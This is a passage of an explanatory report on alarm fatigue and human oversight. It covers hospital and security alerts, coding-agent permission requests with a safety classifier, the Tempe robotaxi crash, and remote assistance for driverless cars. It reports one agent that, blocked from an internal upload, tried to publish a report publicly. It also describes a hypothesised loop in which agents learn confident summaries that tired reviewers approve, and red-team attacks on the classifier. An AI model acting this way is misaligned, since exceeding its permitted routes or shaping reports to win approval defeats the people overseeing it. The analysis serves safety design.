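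One of the original studies they cite, published by Drew and colleagues in 2014, covered a month of recordings from 461 patients in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. The monitors generated more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about 1.3 every ten minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear about 2.6 in that time. That is above the threshold for poor performance in the plant standards. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 88.8% were false.

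Other studies count every alarm that nobody needs to act on, whether false or true. For example, a monitor may correctly detect a dip in a patient's oxygen that ends by itself within seconds. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. The nurses may have been busier at those times, but the finding fits the idea that people stop trusting an alarm that rarely matters. The plant rule, which allows an alarm only if the operator should do something about it, would remove these true alarms as well as false ones.

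In a security operations centre, analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Conklin and colleagues report that these teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and consider 83% to be false. The figures are analysts' estimates from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection products and so has an interest in the problem. Taken literally, they mean that each team receives about 760 genuine alerts a day. That seems too many to be real attacks, so the alerts counted as genuine probably include a lot of harmless activity that the software detected correctly. Analysts learn which kinds of alert have an innocent explanation at their organisation and start to ignore them.

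Ignoring a whole category of alarms is more dangerous in security than in a plant, because an attacker, unlike a leaking valve, can choose which alarms to set off. An attacker who knows which alerts a team ignores can disguise an attack as one of them, or can trigger thousands of harmless alerts to distract the team. Security teams therefore need to suppress alerts narrowly, for example for one known program on one machine, and check regularly that the reason for suppressing them still holds.

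### When an AI agent asks for permission

Like an alarm, a coding agent's request for permission interrupts someone, who has to decide whether anything is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative in March 2026, described the agent's default as asking before every file change and command. That default treats a harmless test run the same way as the deletion of a database, and no plant would accept such a rule for its alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to what they approve.

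Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to say no when the question was worth their attention.

Approval requests also take up a lot of developers' time. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. At the 49 seconds a plant operator needs for each alarm, 200 requests would take 2 hours and 43 minutes. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

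Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced one approval request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

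The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. A tired person approving a long series of requests therefore adds almost nothing as a second check.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code or customers of their own to protect, so people at work may well be more careful. But real users could be four times as attentive as the testers and still catch less than the classifier. A comparison of real sessions is less convincing, because users chose which mode to use and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

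In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This last rule is a small example of leftover design, because the user gets a run of requests just when the agent is behaving strangely. It would probably be better to stop the agent and show the user what it has been trying to do, since most software agents, unlike a chemical reaction in a refinery, can be paused while the operator catches up.

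### Applying the alarm review to an agent

A designer can review an agent's requests in the same way as a plant's alarms, by asking what a person would add to each decision. For a coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | What a person can add | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read project files, run tests | Almost nothing | Allow and log |
| Edit files in the project | A judgement of the whole change | Review all the edits together |
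| Install unfamiliar software | Knowledge of whether the project needs it | Ask, with the reason and the source |
| Delete live data, publish private code | Confirmation that someone really intends it | Block, or require a separate check |

This assumes the agent works on a copy of the project, where it can undo a bad edit. A "don't ask again" button should work like shelving an alarm, with a narrow scope and an expiry time. Many of the rules Claude Code users wrote were much too broad. Permission to run any Python program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything, and the classifier now ignores rules like that.

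### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that approval fatigue is part of a larger problem. The user of an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Supervising it properly means following a plan with many steps, reading long records of what the agent did and predicting what each action might cause. Current interfaces do little to help, so users approve requests quickly. Like Bainbridge, they also expect unused skills to fade, in this case critical thinking.

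They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on approvals as a sign of good work, it may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve. Users would then see even less of the information they need to judge the agent's work, and their approvals would become an even worse guide for training.

Anthropic's testers became less likely to catch danger as a session went on, which fits the claim about fatigue. The evidence for lasting damage to people's abilities is weaker, because much of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than from people who supervised an agent. It includes self-reports and early brain measurements. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not show that it has happened. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that overseers can still exercise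 judgement when asked a sensible question.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- friction at important moments, such as asking users what assumption their approval depends on
- choosing which decisions need approval, and grouping related actions for review
- monitoring the overseer, for example by checking whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same
- training, including regular practice without AI
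- breaks, rotation and shifts
- roles in which overseers have the necessary expertise and gain nothing from approving

These remedies all draw on the operator's limited attention. A question that makes an operator think takes time, and by the hundredth request the operator will answer it carelessly. A team should therefore cut the number of requests before adding friction to the rest. Monitoring operators raises the same concern about surveillance as tracking their accuracy, and operators who know what is measured can learn to score well without reviewing any better.

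Mitchell and colleagues discuss three objections, one of which is that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Many Claude Code users adapted by turning the checks off.

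Another objection is that better tools and explanations will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase unwarranted trust and take energy to read. Better interfaces also don't relieve fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues' argument seems right for tools that help people review more, but weaker for tools that leave people less to review. They recommend automated checks only for properties that need no judgement. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, has to judge whether an action fits what the user wanted, and in the experiment it did this far better than the people did.

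The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce them if the people giving the feedback are worn out. Current agents still need some check. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it.

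### When it is safer to ask less

Cutting requests creates the risk that the important one never reaches anybody. Whether this is worth it depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that a filter flags, r the chance that a person stops a dangerous action when they see only flagged ones, and q the chance that they stop it when they see everything. If the filter asks the person about the actions it flags and allows the rest, it prevents more harm when:

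s × r > q

With the figures from Anthropic's experiment, s is 0.89 and q is 0.136, so r has to be above about 15%. A person who sees only a few suspicious requests a day can probably manage that. This result, based on data from real people, supports the finding of Turan's simulation that asking about more actions can make a system less safe.

Filtering approval requests can make a system less safe when there are few requests to begin with. Suppose an engineer approves five changes a day to a hospital's live systems and would stop 95% of the dangerous ones (an invented figure). If a filter flagged only 89% of the dangerous changes and let the rest through, more of them would reach the live systems even if the engineer stopped every one that was flagged. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

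The formula also gives every miss the same weight. A filter may miss the same kind of action every time, for every user, whereas different people will miss different things. An attacker can look for such a gap, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic when it tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate across the whole set of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

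As with deferral, someone therefore has to check a sample of the cases that no person saw. Conklin and colleagues, who have designed but not yet tested an alert system for submarine crews, would record every such case for this purpose. But random samples usually miss rare errors. If one hidden action in 10,000 is dangerous, a team that checks 100 at random each week will find one about every two years. Most of the team's checks should be on actions just below the filter's threshold, new kinds of action, and anything that resembles a past incident.

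A later check also cannot undo the harm if an agent publishes a password or destroys data that has no backup. The designer should block such actions outright or always require a person's approval, and keep the list of actions that need approval short enough that the person still reads each request.

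## Handing problems to people in time

An operator can read a request carefully and still have no time to act on it. Whether to rely on a person at all therefore depends partly on how fast a failure does harm, and Bainbridge proposed a rule for making that choice.

If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it automatically, without waiting for anyone. For example, a bank's software can hold a suspicious payment overnight and leave an analyst to look at it in the morning. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so either the automation or the pilot has to stabilise it. The choice depends on how much time there is:

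| Kind of failure | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | The machine stops automatically |
| Stopping is not an option, and harm follows within seconds | The machine responds automatically, however much that costs to build |
| There is a little more time | An operator carries out a well-rehearsed response, and the machine takes any actions the operator has no time for |
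| The process will stay safe for several minutes | An operator works out what is happening and decides what to do |

Bainbridge added that if engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response to a very fast failure, and its consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. Rehearsed responses depend on operators practising them often on a realistic simulator, and on engineers understanding the possible failures well enough to be sure that the practice covers them all.

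Automation can also hide a slow failure until the operator has little time to respond. Suppose a tank has a small leak, and the controller compensates by opening the inlet valve a little wider every few minutes. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it falls. The leak may have started an hour earlier, but the operator has only the last few minutes to deal with it. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should monitor for unusual changes, such as the valve's steady opening, and should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

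### How long it takes to take over

Driving simulators provide some of the best measurements of takeover time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading.

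Touching the wheel is only the beginning. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control. Situation awareness can take longer still in a complicated system, as with the plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A handover to a person makes sense only if:

time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

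Designers should use figures from slow operators to set the time allowed for a handover. A car that gives drivers the median takeover time will leave half of them without enough time.

The handover message can shorten the middle term. It should tell the operator what has gone wrong, what the machine is doing about it, how long they have and what will happen if they do nothing. In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how people help their vehicles remotely, and some described their handovers. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned next move. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that if nobody answers a driverless truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, so a slow answer delays the truck but shouldn't cause a crash.

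### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Company procedures required the operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and video:

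| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The first alert sounds |
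| 0.02 | The operator steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and some of the company's operators had encountered such pedestrians.

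Uber suppressed the braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the one-second delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would slow down gradually and sound an alert. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. This was a clear case of leftover design, because the operator was left to handle the emergencies that were too severe for the software.

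The same car handled routine handovers much better, and would have given its operator more warning about leaving the area it had maps for than about a person in the road. It alerted her before it left the mapped area, and if she did not respond, it alerted her again and slowed down.

An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. The car was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. At 44 mph, it could have stopped in about 22 metres with hard braking, which would have left the driver 85 metres, or just over four seconds, to notice her and react. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from her.

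The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down about six seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and precautions against complacency as contributing factors. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the operator should not have been named as the cause, because 72 uneventful completions of the test route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable.

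Green is right about the design, though "inevitable" seems too strong for someone who was watching television. The experiments on vigilance found that people miss more signals over time, not that they stop looking. Still, Uber could expect that some operator would eventually look away at the wrong moment, whoever was to blame. The company recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. It had also removed the second operator from each car, which gave the remaining one more to do and left nobody to notice if she stopped paying attention.

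After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also re-enabled Volvo's safety systems and, when a collision was unavoidable, let the car brake as hard as its software allowed to reduce the severity. By Bainbridge's rule, the changes to braking matter most, because even two attentive people may need longer than 1.2 seconds to react.

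### Robotaxis that ask for help

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has people help its cars on request rather than watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes this service, called remote assistance. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round it, the software sends a request to a pool of human agents. An available agent certified for that kind of request answers it or suggests a path. The software then accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool.

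Waymo adds in its letter to Markey that agents answer a car's request in seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. The car keeps driving while it waits, and the software alone is responsible for avoiding collisions.

This is a much better division of work than the one in Tempe. The software handles anything that must be decided within seconds, and people get questions that can wait. But a waiting car is a bigger problem in the middle of a junction than in a side street, and the service also relies on few cars needing an agent at the same time.

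### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes what followed. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

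This time, many cars sent requests close together, and a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets and made the congestion worse. As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began updating the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

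Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes them as unable to navigate junctions without working signals, which can't be generally true. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the power cut, which is plausible because police had to direct traffic by hand and the city was telling residents to stay at home. But Waymo does not say how many crossings failed, how many requests there were or how long the longest wait was, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its cars contributed to the gridlock.

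Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considers what else might have gone wrong in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The phone network could have failed, or the cars could have rejected every suggestion the agents made. He has also seen companies in the industry manage their queues badly when requests exceed capacity, which can cause longer delays than understaffing alone would. He labels all this as speculation. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog, but has not confirmed whether its way of sorting requests made it worse.

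Photographs from that day show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If car A can't move until car B does, an agent who answers A first wastes time. Smith points out that a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam. Agents would need a map of the whole jam, and the queue should give priority to the cars blocking the most traffic.

### Why the average ratio says little

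In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or 43 vehicles per agent. An agent's workload depends on how much help those vehicles need. The ratio would be comfortable if each needed ten seconds of help a day, but unworkable if each needed an hour.

In a crisis, the important number is how many cars request help at the same time. If 5% of the fleet does, 70 agents receive 150 requests, and 80 cars have to wait. The table shows how long the last car waits if each request takes two minutes (an invented figure) and every agent can answer every request.

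| Share of the fleet asking at once | Requests | Longest wait with 70 agents | Longest wait with 105 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | None | None |
| 5% | 150 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 300 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 600 | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |

If each request took ten seconds, the last of the 600 would wait only 80 seconds. So the handling time matters as much as the number of agents. Helping a car in gridlock may take far longer than answering a simple question. The table also leaves out new requests. In a blackout, a car that gets past one dark signal may need help again at the next, and a car that blocks a junction creates problems for those behind it. These requests are not independent, so queueing formulas that assume independent arrivals do not apply.

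A daily total can be just as misleading. Waymo says that its cars asked for help only occasionally, but suppose each of the 7,000 crossings had taken 30 seconds of an agent's time. That would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. A manager who planned from that total would see no shortage.

Not every agent can handle every request. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and only a specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, towing and the police. If an emergency produces mainly that kind of work, well below 70 people are available to do it.

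### Wrong answers and missing figures

A person can also answer in time but be wrong. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office analyses the companies' replies, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

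That assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, and the software can keep the car from moving. But the software requests an interpretation of a scene when its own is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Designers should therefore assume that an agent's interpretation can cause an accident. For a few questions, such as whether a school bus is loading, the safer rule may be for the car to wait whenever the agent's answer differs from the software's.

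Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Both are possible, but the office has no evidence for either. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The extra tenth of a second makes little difference to whether someone recognises a stop sign.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests themselves and make fewer per mile as the software improves. This is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by their number of requests, but it doesn't justify keeping workload secret, because outsiders need to know the number of requests and the time each one takes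 to calculate whether a company has enough agents.

Even an average rate would not have predicted the blackout. Regulators would learn more from the most requests open at once, the longest wait during the worst hour of the year, and where the cars waited. Companies could report these figures without revealing how their software works. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation.

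### The disruption of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again after the Independence Day fireworks. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), dozens were stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power, and some stood still so long that they had to be towed. The bridge was closed, and many people in the area lost phone service. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion".

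No public evidence shows that this disruption had the same cause as the blackout, when there were too few agents to handle requests from too many cars. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, told the station that a few dozen agents cannot free 100 cars at once, and that a car without a connection cannot get help at all. Both points are true in general, but he was not reporting what had happened that night. If the phone network was the problem, more agents would not have helped.

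The cause is just as unclear from other accounts. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that Waymo's cars had stopped in traffic lanes and brought key streets to a standstill. Uber also blamed Waymo, but the two companies compete for the same passengers. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, notes that more people than expected had come to the city, many in their own cars.

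In his letter, Lurie wrote that, according to reports, "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). These overrides are meant to help emergency services when a car is in the way. If they did fail, the cars lacked a backup that should work without a remote agent. Lurie asked the state to require a working override and proof that robotaxis can cope with large incidents. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

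### Preparing for many requests at once

Every remote assistance service needs a safe way for a vehicle to stop, because connections fail and operators are sometimes busy. Aurora's truck can usually pull over on a freeway. A robotaxi in gridlock may have to stop in a traffic lane, which protects its passengers but could block an ambulance. Bainbridge's rule is to shut down automatically when doing so causes little disruption, but the disruption depends on how many vehicles stop together. It can range from a nuisance when one robotaxi stops to the closure of a district when fifty stop there.

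Smith has argued for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop. Engineers class a car as level 4 if it can reach safety without human help and as level 3 if it needs a person to take over when it can't continue. If a car pauses in moving traffic where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, even if its maker calls it level 4.

Companies can also let agents move a stranded car in limited ways. Tesla's agents can drive one remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets specialists prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. Such tools need a working connection and an agent's full attention, so they are better suited to one badly placed car than to a hundred stranded at once.

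Reserve staff are the most obvious remedy for a backlog, but they are expensive. In the table above, adding 35 agents, or 50% more, cuts the longest wait for 300 requests from eight minutes to four, but on most days those extra agents would have nothing to do. A company could save money by training staff from other departments and calling them in when needed, but in a blackout the backlog may form before they have logged on.

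Another way to protect the agents is to reduce the number of cars. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and, when necessary, moves requests to another centre, brings in more staff or makes fewer robotaxis available. This last measure is a protected-workload design because it limits the service to what the agents can handle. Waymo did something similar when it suspended its service, but only after the backlog had formed. A company could set the threshold in advance, for example by refusing new rides in a district once the wait for an agent exceeds 30 seconds. The threshold should be low because cars already on the road still have to return to their depots.

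When many cars need the same information, one person can provide it to all of them. For example, an agent or the electricity company could confirm to every car in a district that the power is out there. Waymo's software update works roughly like this. A mistake would also reach every car, so a company should share only facts that are the same for all of them, such as that the signals are out in the district, but not whether a junction is clear. The shared information should also expire, or cars may treat a working red light as broken after the power returns.

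Removing unnecessary requests is usually the most effective remedy, because it works with any number of cars and does not depend on the phone network. It is also part of Waymo's solution, which seems sensible because a check that suited a small fleet produced a backlog when a large one met thousands of dark traffic signals on the same day.

Before removing a check, though, a company should find out how often it changed what the car did. If agents had answered 3,000 of these requests without correcting the car once, corrections would probably be needed in fewer than one in 1,000 requests. But if the agents had got used to clicking "yes", their approvals would be very weak evidence, and the company should compare a sample of the answers with recordings of what happened at the junction. Waymo has not published such figures.

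Better software can remove the requests that engineers foresee, such as those caused by traffic lights losing power, but the next surge may come from a flood, a parade or a faulty update. Reserve staff are most valuable in these surges, because people can deal with situations that nobody programmed the car to handle. To keep those staff available, a company should reduce routine requests without then cutting the number of agents to match.

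## Adjusting the workload during a shift

Reserve staff protect operators from rare surges, but load also rises and falls within an ordinary shift. Adaptive automation takes on more of the work when the operator is busy and gives it back when they are not. It works as a loop:

1. Estimate the operator's load.
2. Compare the estimate with a band that has an upper and a lower limit.
3. If the load is above the band, move work to the software or to a colleague. If it is below, give the operator more to do.
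4. Wait for the change to take effect, then estimate again.

A badly designed loop switches back and forth. Suppose the software takes over a task when the operator is busy more than 70% of the time, and returns it as soon as the load drops below 70%. An operator at 75% hands over a task that fills 15% of their time and drops to 60%. The software then returns the task, which puts the operator back at 75%. To avoid this, the designer needs two thresholds:

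return threshold + size of the task ≤ takeover threshold

Here the software should keep the task until the load falls below 55%. Averaging the estimate over a longer period, or setting a minimum time between switches, also steadies the loop but slows its response to a sudden surge.

Switching a task between manual and automatic control also adds workload. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments with 40 people each and found that some extra workload lingered after the switch. A switch that relieves the operator for only a minute or two may therefore not be worth making.

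### Ways to estimate load

| Source of the estimate | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Body sensors | Brain activity, heart rate, eye movements | Effort, stress, fatigue and surprise can look alike |
| Task performance | Speed, errors | May decline only once the operator is in trouble |
| Cognitive model | A simulation of how a person does the tasks | Someone has to build and check a model of each task |
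| Surroundings | Air traffic, weather, length of the queue | Misses differences between people |

Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that performance can be a misleading sign of workload, because people often keep it steady for a while by trying harder. Someone who watches a highly automated system may also do too little for the software to measure. Body sensors give a continuous reading, but they may not be a better trigger for adjusting the workload. Vogl cites a 2013 study in which triggers based on heart rate moved tasks more often than triggers based on performance, though moving tasks more often does not necessarily help the operator more.

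A cognitive model could predict what would happen if the software moved a particular task. *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* describes one built with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking. The model is meant to predict, for example, whether an operator who is doing badly would improve with one fewer task. The third step of the loop requires this kind of prediction, but the model's first test had only eight participants.

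Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, compared several sources of data directly. Professional helicopter pilots flew a routine patrol and a difficult rescue in a realistic simulator, and rated their own load aloud at key moments. A machine-learning model then predicted whether each rating was high or low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored:

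- 0.70 with heart, breathing and eye data
- 0.76 with data on how the pilots used the controls and radio
- 0.78 with data on the helicopter's movements and autopilot
- 0.84 with everything

Body sensors were the least informative source here, although combining the sources worked best. The researchers had usable data from only seven pilots and did not record brain activity. The model also seemed less accurate when the work did not show up in the flight data. People who review an AI's decisions mostly read and think, so the number and difficulty of their waiting cases is probably a better starting point for estimating workload than mouse movements.

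### Brain signals in air traffic control

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tested a complete loop with 12 students finishing three years of training as air traffic controllers. Each wore a cap of electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The students first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic so that the software could learn how each person's brain rhythms differed between the two. It could tell the easy and hard periods apart about 75% of the time. During the experiment, it averaged its estimate over 30 seconds and compared the result with a single threshold for each student.

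Every student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with adaptive help and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes, built up over the next five and stayed heavy for the last five. When the estimate crossed the threshold, the radar display changed in four ways:

- it showed only critical alarms
- it hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector
- it highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio
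- it drew a moving box around aircraft at risk of collision

The help came on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic (p = 0.04, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). In heavy traffic, the brain-based estimate of load was lower with the help than without it (p = 0.04). Students also responded faster over the whole scenario (p = 0.045). They rated their workload somewhat lower in a questionnaire, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

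These results suggest that the display helped, but they don't show that brain signals were the right trigger. Aricò and colleagues compared adaptive help only with no help, not with leaving the new display on throughout or turning it on when the number of aircraft passed a limit. Heavy traffic always came at the end, so a count of aircraft might have triggered the help at about the same time. The study had 12 students and its p-values were just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the benefits might not appear in a larger study.

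Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tried the opposite adjustment, giving work back to people with too little to do. Fourteen professional air traffic controllers supervised highly automated traffic in two 45-minute sessions. In one session, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the software checked the controllers' brain signals every five minutes and returned tasks such as accepting aircraft and resolving conflicts if their vigilance had been mostly low.

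The brain-based vigilance score fell by 21.4% between the first and last five minutes of the adaptive session, compared with 49.9% in the other session. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner, but this may be because the manual mode highlighted aircraft they had neglected. The study could not measure whether they controlled traffic better. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they should also test switching at random times, which might keep controllers alert too.

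### Newer tests

Recent work has not settled whether using brain signals to adjust workload is worth the effort. Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, had 15 Dutch military pilots practise in a simulator that made each exercise harder or easier according to their brain activity. The pilots' flying and reported workload did not differ significantly from when the exercises got harder in a fixed order. Each pilot flew only five two-minute exercises under each arrangement, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The study also tested the system in training, where a wrong adjustment does less harm than in live work.

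CODA, a European project that ended in February 2026, tried to predict peaks in air traffic controllers' workload and bring in AI support before the peaks caused problems. The project reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in its final tests, but its summary gives no figures. *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation* (Bonelli, 2026) places CODA at technology readiness level 2, near the bottom of a nine-level scale. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sensibly specifies CODA's adaptive strategy for non-critical support tasks. According to the review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (2026), systems that detect falling vigilance and respond automatically "remain largely absent" from air traffic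 control.

The loop can also move work to another person, which fatigue-aware deferral methods tend to overlook. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, did this for a hospital robot that needs help when, for example, it cannot grasp a medicine box. Their software scores each operator as follows and sends the problem to whoever scores highest:

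score = ability × (reward − share of the work so far)

Ability measures how well the person's skills match the problem. The reward is higher for people who have solved past problems quickly, and that speed counts for more when the current problem is urgent.

In a simulation with one operator beside the robot and a slower one working remotely, the pair solved 95% of problems in time, compared with 78% under random assignment. In a test with real people, the robot also spent less time idle. Random assignment is easy to beat, though, and sending all urgent problems to the nearby operator might have achieved much of the gain. The assignment formula also uses each person's share of the work since the session began, so it can assign a problem to someone who is busy now rather than to a colleague who was busy an hour ago.

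### A proposal for submarine crews

Conklin and colleagues want to estimate an operator's workload without using attached sensors. The operator is a submarine's fire control technician, who tracks other vessels and plans the use of weapons. In their design, the technician also monitors the security of a network with nearly a thousand devices. An AI investigates suspicious events and writes step-by-step explanations for the technician to review.

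The submarine's combat system already records much of what affects the technician's workload. The proposal turns these records into rules:

| | Low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Deep | Surfaced for communications, or at the dock | Periscope depth, or travelling on the surface |
| Contacts (vessels and other objects the crew is tracking) | Fewer than 5, or all more than about 3 nautical miles away | 5 to 15 | More than 15 |

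Load is also high if there have been three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, a torpedo tube is open, a torpedo is in the water or a person is overboard.

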